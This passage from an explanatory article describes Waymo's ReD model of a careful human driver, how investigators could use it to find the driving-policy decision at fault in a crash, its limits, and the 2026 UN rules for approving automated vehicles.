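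ReD also reproduced many human failures. On the middle path, the oncoming car headed straight for the driver, who could not tell whether it would continue or turn back. Most people crashed, and ReD crashed in 82% of runs. When the researchers let ReD evaluate ten times as many plans, its collision rate fell to 52%.

Waymo describes ReD as a "careful, competent human driver". The published comparison supports the narrower claim that ReD resembles attentive people in driving simulators. The model leaves out distraction, and distraction may explain why about 10% of participants in one version of the third conflict crashed without reacting. But the researchers fitted the model to ordinary participants rather than people selected for careful driving.

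### Finding the decision at fault

To judge a crash, an investigator can put ReD in the car's place in a simulation and run the simulation many times. If ReD usually avoids the crash, the driving policy did worse than an attentive person would have. The investigator needs the positions and movements of the vehicles, but not the policy's weights, action values or reward function.

An investigator could find the decision at fault by letting ReD take over at different moments. Suppose it avoids the crash in 95 of 100 runs when it takes over four seconds before impact, in 90 at three seconds, and in 10 at two seconds. The investigator should then look most closely at the policy's choices between three and two seconds before impact. ReD should observe the scene before taking over, because otherwise it would start without the surprise that an attentive driver would already have accumulated.

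This can give a different answer from a search for the last moment when the crash was physically avoidable. In the conflict where a car turned right without stopping, people and ReD often crashed. A version of ReD that made a new plan at every step, without waiting for surprise to build up, avoided every collision. The crash was therefore physically avoidable, but an ordinary attentive driver could not be expected to avoid it.

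Supporters of the human standard can argue that it is demanding but achievable, and that it avoids blaming a car for every crash that looks avoidable in hindsight. The version with instant reactions also did worse in another conflict, because it braked to a stop too early and could no longer steer out of the oncoming car's way. Opponents can argue that a self-driving car doesn't need 0.2 seconds to move a foot to the brake. If a car can safely react faster than a person, matching a person's collision rate may be too low a goal.

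ReD cannot show why the policy made the mistake. The cause could be a missed detection, a poor value estimate or a reward function that made the risk worthwhile, and each needs a different repair. ReD assumes that other road users do not react to it, and it doesn't model how fog or darkness affects what a driver sees. It also doesn't model how well people notice movement across their path, such as a pedestrian stepping into the road.

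### What vehicle-approval rules require

International vehicle rules now also refer to a careful driver. In June 2026, UN News (2026) reported on new United Nations rules for automated driving. The law firm Bennett Jones writes in its briefing *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* that the rules consist of UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation No. 26, and that they require a system to be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver.

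The rules require several kinds of evidence:

- an audited system for managing safety throughout the vehicle's life
- credible tests, including evidence that any simulator used is reliable
- monitoring and reporting of how the vehicles perform on the road
- a device in the vehicle that records safety-relevant data

Manufacturers gather evidence in a safety case, which Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) defines as a structured, evidence-based argument that the vehicle is safe enough for the market. According to a session report published by GlobalAutoRegs, the draft rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests.

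The rules therefore require more than good crash statistics, but none of these main requirements is to explain why the system made a particular decision. A manufacturer could include such explanations in its safety case. It could also use a model like ReD to support the comparison with a careful driver, though Waymo is still working with regulators and standards organisations to agree on how to use such models.

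Bennett Jones also reports that an automated driving system cannot rely on learning that modifies the system in real time. A manufacturer could train a policy by reinforcement learning before approval, but the policy could not keep learning on the road. This helps investigators, because the policy they examine after a crash can be the same one that controlled the car.

The recorded data may limit what investigators can find out. One proposed amendment to the draft, listed by GlobalAutoRegs, would require images from seven seconds before a triggering event to seven seconds after it. This period would cover the whole response in the oncoming-car experiment, where people typically reacted 3.5 to 4.5 seconds after the other car began to move across, but it could miss an earlier mistake, such as choosing the wrong lane ten seconds before a crash. Images also do not record the policy's action values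 or the alternatives it considered. To reconstruct those, investigators would need a copy of the policy and its other inputs.
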